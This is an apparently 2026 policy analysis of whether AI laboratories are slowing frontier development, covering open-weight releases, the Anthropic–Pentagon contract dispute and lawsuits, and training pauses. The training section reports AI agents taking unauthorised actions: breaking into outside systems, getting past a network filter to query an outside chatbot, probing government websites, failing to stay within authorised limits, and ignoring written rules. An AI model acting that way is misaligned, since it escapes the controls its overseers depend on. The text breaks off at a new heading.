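### A release well behind the frontier and one near it

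Two numbers are useful for judging a release:

held back = score of the laboratory's best closed model − score of the released model

added = score of the released model − score of the best open-weight model already out

The first roughly measures how much capability the laboratory kept for itself. The second better reflects the effect on pace, since other developers gain little from a model weaker than one they can already download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came out eleven days apart in the summer of 2025. The table uses Epoch's scores, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

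| | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 5 August 2025 | 25 July 2025 |
| Score | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| Gap from xAI's Grok 4, a closed model released on 9 July (147.4) | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| The laboratory's own closed model | GPT-5, 7 August (150.0) | Qwen3-Max, September (144.9) |
| Held back | 9.2 | −0.9 |
| Added | −5.0, compared with Qwen3-235B | 3.6, compared with DeepSeek-R1's May version |

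OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, which scored about nine points higher. Alibaba's next closed model scored slightly lower than its open model, Qwen3-235B, so Alibaba doesn't appear, from these scores, to have held back a stronger model. Qwen3-235B therefore probably did more to help other developers catch up, although the ranges overlap and the true difference could be small.

The index also omits model size. *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025) reported that gpt-oss-120b could run on a single specialised chip and the smaller gpt-oss model on a laptop. The release may therefore have given developers with little computing power something new, even though it did not surpass the most capable models already available.

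By 2026, open releases as close to the frontier as Qwen3-235B had become rarer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. That 6.6-point gap is the same as the one between gpt-oss and Grok 4.

### OpenAI since gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not published the weights of a general language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Its open releases since gpt-oss have been specialised tools rather than more capable successors. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced versions of gpt-oss that sort messages according to a safety policy. LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) records the release in 2026 of a small model that finds personal data in text.

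OpenAI also released no open-weight models in the weeks after Altman endorsed pacing. Its list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 has five entries, including GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and none is open-weight. This has almost no value as evidence, because OpenAI published only one new general open-weight family in the nearly seven years before September 2026, so a six-week gap was to be expected anyway.

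Competition seems the best explanation for OpenAI's pattern. In heise online's view, gpt-oss was an answer to Chinese models in particular, and OpenAI could win over developers with a model nine points below GPT-5 without losing many customers. Safety may matter more now, since on 17 August 2026 Brockman warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. But three days earlier Z.ai had announced such a model, which competes with OpenAI's own, so the warning also fits a commercial motive.

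### Meta's return to open weights

Meta has changed direction twice on releasing weights. It published its Llama models for years, under licences that Epoch classes as restricted. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model. Then, on 10 August 2026, it published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and is small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which is looser than Llama's.

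Competition explains both changes better than safety does. If Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish in April, a stronger version should have been more dangerous in August. Yet that month Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's best model. Muse Spark had scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, about one point below GPT-5.4, so Meta finally had a model it could sell against the leaders. By August the strongest open models were Chinese, and Zuckerberg was asking for looser American rules on training data so that domestic companies could compete. Meta's heavy spending on its new superintelligence team may also have influenced the April decision.

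All of this happened before 12 September. The promise about Muse Spark 1.2 is the one to watch after that date, but Mint reports no date for the release, so Meta has no deadline to miss. If Meta publishes the weights, it will have kept the promise and made it slightly easier for others to catch up. If it holds them back for safety, it should name a test and a condition for ending the delay, as Z.ai did. If it gives no explanation and keeps selling access to the model, revenue is the likelier reason.

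Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). If Meta publishes those criteria before it decides on Muse Spark 1.2, outsiders can check the decision against them.

### xAI's dates and Google's Gemma

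Musk has promised to publish the weights of three older Grok models. In March 2024 he said that xAI would publish Grok that week, and it did. In February 2025 he promised Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months, and in early August he promised it for the following week. xAI published the weights, labelled Grok 2.5, a little late, on 23 August. Musk said that day that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or around February 2026.

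xAI does not appear to have met that date. Epoch's data, which run to late May 2026, still list the smaller Grok-3 mini as available only through an API, though this is only indirect evidence about Grok 3 itself. A missed date isn't restraint unless the company says so at the time, and this one fell long before Musk wrote "Dario is right". Old models also have little effect on pace. Grok-3 mini scored 141.2, well below open models that anyone could download by the end of 2025.

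The Grok 2.5 licence forbids using the model to train other general-purpose models, apart from modified versions of Grok itself. Like Anthropic's ban on building competing models, this protects the laboratory from competitors but doesn't slow its own development.

Google publishes small open models under the name Gemma and keeps Gemini closed. This split makes commercial sense because small models attract developers without replacing the product Google sells. Google released the first Gemma in February 2024 and new generations in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. The longest gap was about 13 months, so a gap lasting until May 2027 would still fit Google's past schedule. Epoch classes the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 as having restricted use, but a checker should go by the licence. Releasing a Gemma model nearly as capable as Gemini would be a change of policy, and so would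 announcing the end of the series.

### Comparison with Chinese laboratories and Mistral

Z.ai's two-week delay shows why comparisons matter. If Meta or OpenAI had held back weights for two weeks in late September, many people would have attributed the delay to the statements about pacing. Z.ai delayed its release in August without making any such statement. Safety is the most likely reason, since the company gave the partners access and then released the model as planned, though warning that a model is almost too dangerous to publish also advertises it. The delay did not restrict Z.ai's own use of GLM-5.3, so it was a safeguard against misuse.

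The French company Mistral is a useful comparison because it publishes strong models but was not among the four laboratories whose heads endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. It released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. A stricter licence or a longer delay for Mistral Large 4 would suggest an industry-wide cause, such as fear of cyberattacks, and similar changes at Meta or Google would then be weaker evidence of pacing.

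American policy could give companies another reason to publish model weights, unrelated to research or the distribution of power. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources quoted by The Straits Times. A company that publishes a model's weights may therefore face less government scrutiny than one that sells access to its model.

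### Why Anthropic's closed weights are not evidence

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so the lack of a weight release since September does not indicate a change.

Suppose a laboratory that publishes model weights as regularly as Meta promises to slow down. It has a 40% chance of publishing its next large model within six months if it means the promise and a 70% chance if it doesn't. The chance that it publishes nothing is then 60% if it means the promise and 30% if it doesn't, so six months without a release would double the odds that it means the promise and raise the starting estimate from 25% to 40%. For Anthropic, the chance of publishing nothing is about 99% either way, so the estimate would stay at 25%.

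The same reasoning applies to any call by Anthropic for legal limits on open weights. Such limits would restrict Meta, Mistral and Z.ai but not Anthropic, so asking for them would not show that Anthropic was willing to slow down, even if the limits were good policy.

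## Checking government contracts

A government can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Muse Glimmer without signing anything with the company that made it. To use a closed model, it needs an agreement with the laboratory or with a firm that resells access. Governments publish more about their purchases than private customers do, but they publish least about military and intelligence work.

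### Four kinds of agreement

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, often tries out new technology through a prototype agreement. These agreements are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules, and if the prototype works, the department can give the same company a production contract without inviting other bids. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing office, negotiates prices that all civilian agencies can use. In a classified deployment, the model runs on secure government networks, often through a cloud provider or defence contractor. In a testing agreement, a government body examines a model, normally without buying it.

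| Form | Example | Public trace | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement | The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four laboratories | Pentagon award notices; the federal database USAspending | Most of the terms, and often the individual tasks |
| Civilian price list | GSA's August 2025 agreement with Anthropic | GSA announcements and price lists | How much each agency uses the model |
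| Classified deployment | Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security agencies | Company announcements and filings; court records | Nearly everything else |
| Testing agreement | The 2024 agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US AI Safety Institute | Announcements; published test results | Results that the testers keep back |

Outside the United States, the British government publishes its larger contracts on Find a Tender, and the European Union has a similar site, Tenders Electronic Daily. Neither helps much with memoranda of understanding, such as those Britain signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These are statements of intent that don't oblige the government to buy anything or the laboratory to deliver anything.

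### Why a ceiling is not money spent

A ceiling is the most that a government may spend under an agreement. Within that limit, the government obligates money by legally committing it to particular work, and only later pays it out. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI with a ceiling of $200 million, but according to the notice it obligated just under $2 million at the start, or about 1% of the ceiling. The rest depended on later decisions. Obligations are therefore a better measure than ceilings of whether a laboratory's government business is growing.

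A contract's price can also understate its reach. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. An award of that size looks trivial in a database, but it can give a very large number of civil servants access to a model.

Federal databases show Pentagon contracts only 90 days after they are signed, so an award signed on 12 September 2026, the day of Amodei's first essay on pacing, would appear around 11 December. If someone searched at the start of December and found no new Pentagon awards, they still couldn't tell whether any had been signed since the essay.

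Contract details can be hard to find even when they aren't classified. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, so a search for payments to Anthropic can miss money that went to a partner first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of Anthropic's terms. In it, Judge Rita Lin drew on emails and draft clauses that would have stayed private if Anthropic had not sued the government. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have had no such case, so any comparison of the five laboratories' contracts has less evidence for those four.

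### Terms that would slow a laboratory

A government contract could support a slowdown if it gave the laboratory the right to withhold a new model on safety grounds. Such a clause might read, "The supplier may decline to deliver a new model, without penalty, until an independent evaluator confirms that its safeguards meet the agreed standard."

A right to withdraw a model already in use would be harder to exercise. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the department's systems, or see what the department asks it. The laboratory could demand that the department stop using a model, but it would have to trust the department to comply. A right to withhold the next model is more practical, because a deployed Claude model doesn't change and the department gets a better one only when Anthropic delivers it.

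Delivery dates also matter. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made it a main criterion for future purchases that the department be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A laboratory could postpone the public release without missing this deadline, but a plan to sell a model to the public first and to the military only after more tests would conflict with it. A contract that required a stronger model by a fixed date would put much more pressure on training.

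Before Anthropic delivers a new model to the department, the department and outside cloud providers already test its security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Their purpose is to establish whether the model suits the customer, but they would be evidence of pacing if a failed test obliged Anthropic to stop building stronger models until it had fixed the fault.

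A laboratory could also decline to bid because the work would require it to develop models too quickly. This would be good evidence if the laboratory gave that reason before the government chose a supplier, because any losing bidder could claim afterwards that it had never wanted the work. As with staged access, the checker would also want to know whether the laboratory itself kept using the model.

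### Pledges about military use

Bans on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance restrict how a customer uses a model. Like the misuse safeguards in API terms, they aren't evidence of whether a company is slowing down, although a company that weakens them after promising to keep them gives some reason to doubt its other promises.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. It kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as protecting software from attack, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems that defend against drones.

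Google made its pledge earlier, in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but removed both promises in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. When he endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan 19 months later, the plan did not require him to restore the pledge, and Google could keep selling to the military without contradicting his endorsement.

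Meta made a similar change in November 2024, when it allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models despite its licence's general ban on military use. All three changes came long before the calls for pacing, so they belong in the baseline.

### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

By 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's was announced in June. Meta was not among the four.

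Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. Its staff had by then gone through 18 months of vetting, after which the department cleared the company to support top secret work. The usage policy for the department was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions.

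In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a wider deployment on its GenAI.mil platform, the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

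Hegseth's January memorandum made the demand a rule for every AI contract. On 24 February 2026 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of sensitive defence systems, or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something essential to national defence. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

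Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on the day of that meeting. In one week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and refused, under heavy pressure, to drop two limits on use. The timing was probably a coincidence, because revising the policy would have taken much longer than a week. The two decisions still give a fair picture of which promises the company was willing to make sacrifices to keep.

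### The designations and the lawsuits

Amodei announced his refusal on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and several other agencies were cutting off Claude.

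The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On the morning the letter arrived, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei about draft terms, writing that "we are very close here". After the letter, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

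Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the rulings relate to each other.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713 of the federal purchasing code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
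| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | The government may not enforce this designation | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts |

In San Francisco, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but by the end of the case the government accepted that the company did not have the access to do so. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* notes that the ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

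The judges in Washington considered largely the same facts. The majority concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that they didn't matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

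On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

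For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, while other agencies can buy it. Even in April, while the designations were in force or in dispute, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited.

### What the ruling means for a right to withhold

Neither court considered pacing, but the appeals court's reasoning could discourage a laboratory from asking for a right to withhold a model on safety grounds. If a supplier's motives are irrelevant, the Pentagon might treat a careful laboratory that says it might not deliver the same way as a hostile one.

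The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports something like this view. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is a reasonable worry for a commander who relies on a model, but it applies more to withdrawing a model than to delaying the next one, because an army that doesn't receive Claude's next version still has the current version, which works as it did before.

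There is also a legal difference, because the law concerns someone who manipulates a product or the information in it, and a company that declines to sell its next product has not obviously manipulated anything. A court might therefore allow a right to withhold. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, so the absence of a clause granting that right from a Pentagon contract is now very weak evidence against a laboratory's sincerity. Its presence would be strong evidence of sincerity, because the laboratory would have risked its defence business to get it.

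### The terms that rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The same week, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. Google would also have to accept it in any new AI contract with the department, because the January memorandum makes no exceptions.

OpenAI announced an agreement for the department's classified network within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for. But the wording OpenAI published also let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, so the limits may add little to what the law already forbids. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the technical "safety layer" in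 the deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on one of his company's worst days. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the full contract.

Whoever was right, the disagreement was about use. None of the published terms gave Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI a reason to train more slowly.

### Government business in Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its business and risks in a document called an S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the founders told investors in their letter that the company already works with the federal government, many state governments and American allies in areas such as child services, social security, cybersecurity and intelligence collection. Anthropic also disclosed that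 its two limits on use had cost it revenue, and described the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

The risk factors also cover the dispute. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its sales and damage its reputation. Anthropic also listed selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* (2026). The company connected these risks to its public positions on safety and regulation. Calling for a slowdown could therefore harm the company even if it never slows down.

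Press accounts of the S-1 give no separate figure for government revenue, but it can be roughly estimated. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $50 million every six months. For comparison, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's total revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025.

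share of revenue in early 2026 = $50 million ÷ $16,300 million ≈ 0.3%

share of revenue in early 2025 = $50 million ÷ $1,160 million ≈ 4.3%

The agreement might have mattered to Anthropic when it signed, but a year later losing it would have had little effect on the company. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor threatened much larger losses. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In an October reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that the company's stance in February "could have seriously damaged the company's future".

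This makes the refusal a costly signal, and a better one than most, because Anthropic knew about both threats before it refused. The refusal is evidence that the company will keep an explicit limit under pressure, and it may justify thinking Anthropic slightly more likely to keep other explicit promises, such as the January date for pretraining. It can't show that the company wants to slow down, because nobody had asked it to choose between a contract and its pace of development.

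### Changes since 12 September

The president had ordered the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems, and the Pentagon had planned to finish by 30 September. Amodei signed the White House Accord with the same president on 29 September. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department claimed to have shifted at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers' models. Anyone who compared Anthropic's contracts in August and October might mistake this removal for Anthropic's own decision to leave military work just after its chief executive called for a slower pace.

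Anthropic is absent from the Pentagon because the government excluded it over limits on use, more than six months before the essay. The company has since tried to reverse the exclusion in court. It would have had little reason to file for a rehearing if it wanted to use its absence as a way to slow down.

thezvi concluded from his reading of the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace development only if the whole industry did. In November, Amodei went further and announced a delay to pretraining. But neither the prospectus nor the announcement ties the pace of development to government sales.

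OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have declined, cancelled or rewritten a government contract to slow down between 12 September and the start of December. No laboratory is known to have done so with a government outside the United States. This finding is weak because of the 90-day delay and the secrecy of classified work. It might change when the autumn's Pentagon awards appear, though database entries will seldom include the relevant clauses.

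The checker can look for new terms as existing agreements end. OpenAI's prototype work was due for completion in July 2026, so a production contract could follow at any time, and it might include a schedule for new models. xAI's agreement to sell Grok to civilian agencies for 42 cents per agency runs until March 2027. If xAI renews it, the checker can compare the two versions for delivery dates and any right to withhold models.

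### Whether government work binds a laboratory to race

Some people who want AI development to slow down think laboratories should avoid military work. A defence ministry wants better models than its adversaries have, and it wants them soon, as Hegseth's 30-day target illustrates. A laboratory that delays may lose the customer, and how quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude suggests that this threat is real. Amodei would slow only as far as the American lead over China allows, and a laboratory with military and intelligence customers will constantly hear how important that lead is.

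The financial part of this argument is weak for Anthropic. A contract worth at most 0.3% of revenue can't force a company to race, especially one that has to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. Private customers exert far more pressure. The political part is stronger. In 2026 the government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and barred military contractors from dealing with the company, and in June it used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. But the export controls covered a public product, so staying out of defence work would not have protected Anthropic from them.

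Supporters of government work reply that officials can't regulate a technology they have never used. This argument has some merit. Before Anthropic offered Mythos outside the company, it briefed senior officials in several agencies, and some of them later got access and could see for themselves how such a model affects computer security. Officials who had only read about it would have found it harder to judge when a new model needed more safeguards.

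The dispute with the Pentagon counts against this reply, however. The department had used Claude for about a year, and tested each version, when Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable the model during a battle. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Judge Lin found the assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". The people who tested Claude presumably understood the technology, but what they knew either didn't reach the people who made the decision or didn't persuade them. Knowledge gained in classified work is even less likely to reach Congress or a civilian regulator.

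Testing agreements are a better way to inform regulators than military contracts. Testers examine a model for dangerous capabilities and can publish what they find, and the government doesn't have to depend on the model for its daily work. A laboratory can also sign a testing agreement without promising to deliver its next model by a certain date. If a laboratory defends its military contracts by saying they educate the government, it is fair to ask whether it gives testers the same models, at least as early, and with as much staff help.

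## Checking training and release schedules

A laboratory that slows down does so in its training runs. API terms, weight releases and government contracts are only indirect evidence of how fast it is building its next model. Outsiders see very little of that work. They have release dates, company announcements and, since the autumn of 2026, the findings of a few people whom Anthropic has let inside.

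### The pauses of August and September

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some training in the summer, after their models broke into outside systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused for several weeks the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

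Transferring pretraining researchers probably slowed Anthropic the most, because they were not making the next model stronger during those weeks. But Anthropic moved them to make repairs after an accident. Adler, who had asked for verifiable pacing, also told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

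The next pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" qualifies all three activities, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, in which a model predicts text and needs no tools. Newspapers took the statement to mean that OpenAI had stopped training these models.

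The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On either account, a security incident explains the pause better than Altman's endorsement of pacing on 12 September does. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI can judge. Outsiders would need the date each activity restarted to measure how long the pause lasted.

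OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Giving up a planned product is a bigger sacrifice than endorsing an essay. But OpenAI's list of releases shows that it had launched another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, by 4 November. Withholding Astra from customers also doesn't prevent OpenAI's researchers from using it.

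Google and xAI are not known to have paused or delayed any training since Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slower pace. Meta delayed the release of a Muse model, not its training.

### What Anthropic restricted in November

Amodei's second essay describes four restrictions, which are easy to confuse.

| Restriction | What stops | What carries on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, from November until at least January | Other research, including smaller-scale experiments | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
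| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | Training | When its systems for detecting misuse are good enough |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's staff | Testing and some use | After more testing and stronger controls |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Safety and security research, and all research with older models | 14 days after training |

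The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining, although Johnson reported it as a delay to a model's public release. The separate hold on releases has no fixed length. The two restrictions affect different models, because a model that has not started pretraining is months away from sale.

Anthropic has not stopped research during the delay. Its staff can keep testing new methods on small models, and the large run can use whatever they have learned by January. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, but outsiders don't know how many used to work on capabilities. If they came from sales, the move would not slow training.

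According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait is supposed to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and how well the wait works depends on those decisions.

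Tech Trenches objects that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. The blog's author runs coding agents under written rules and has seen one ignore a rule twice, so he trusts only restrictions that software enforces. Anthropic could address much of this objection by blocking access to the new model for capabilities research and keeping a log for its evaluators.

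### How much time the restrictions buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how long such measures would delay two milestones. The first is an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

Lifland's (2026) response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the six weeks,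 though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The pretraining delay probably has so little effect because it happens only once and other research continues during it. The waiting period, by contrast, repeats with every new model, so a laboratory would have waited more times by the second milestone than by the first.

All these figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for a 60-to-90-day wait also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous, and it surely is, because Amodei had published no bill by the end of November and Congress is very unlikely to have passed one by January. If only Anthropic waits, another laboratory may reach the milestones first.

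Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He also prefers limiting the computing power that laboratories use for AI research, whereas Amodei is keener on blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Limits on computing power are easier to check, because an evaluator with access to a laboratory's records could compare its chip use with the limit, but would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

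### The prospectus and the share listing

Lotz (2026) reported the training delay as news on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in its S-1 on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said it had "recently" postponed pretraining a new model by over a month to better protect the weights against theft. It listed the delay among its risk factors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

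Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The blog Tech Trenches complains that the company presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as safety leadership eleven days after it. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start.

The S-1 makes the delay more credible, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action. The blog's author accepts this and believes Anthropic did move something. The disclosure also weakens the complaint about timing, since first-day buyers of the shares could already have read about the delay. They had less information about its purpose, because the S-1 gave only the theft of weights as the reason and Amodei added alignment later.

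The word "recently" poses a more awkward problem because it leaves the date of Anthropic's decision to delay unclear. The delay can count as a result of Amodei's first essay if Anthropic decided on it in October, but not if it decided before 12 September. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the date of the decision.

The share price is weak evidence. Tech Trenches says the stock rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, but also notes that the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy. The blog is right that investors did not treat a six-week delay as a serious setback, but they had already known for five weeks about a delay of more than a month.

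Tech Trenches argues more broadly that each of Anthropic's warnings this year came close to a product launch or a financing event. But Anthropic launches products often, releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Of the 183 days from 1 June to 30 November, 82 (about 45%) fall within ten days of one of those launches. An essay published on a random day in that period would have had nearly an even chance of looking suspicious, even without counting financing events.

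Amodei's theory also gives him a reason to seek publicity. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company puts pressure on the others to copy it, and they can copy a delay only if they know about it. He writes that part of this pressure comes from Anthropic's ability to recruit people who admire such practices. This is a fair reason to publish an essay, but it would apply equally if the delay were mostly for show.

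He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. This is compatible with Lifland's figure of two to three days, because customers might get one model up to six weeks later while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities continues almost as before. The delay could therefore lose Anthropic some sales and still add very little safety beyond what Anthropic gains by using the time to protect its weights and improve its training.

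### What release dates can show

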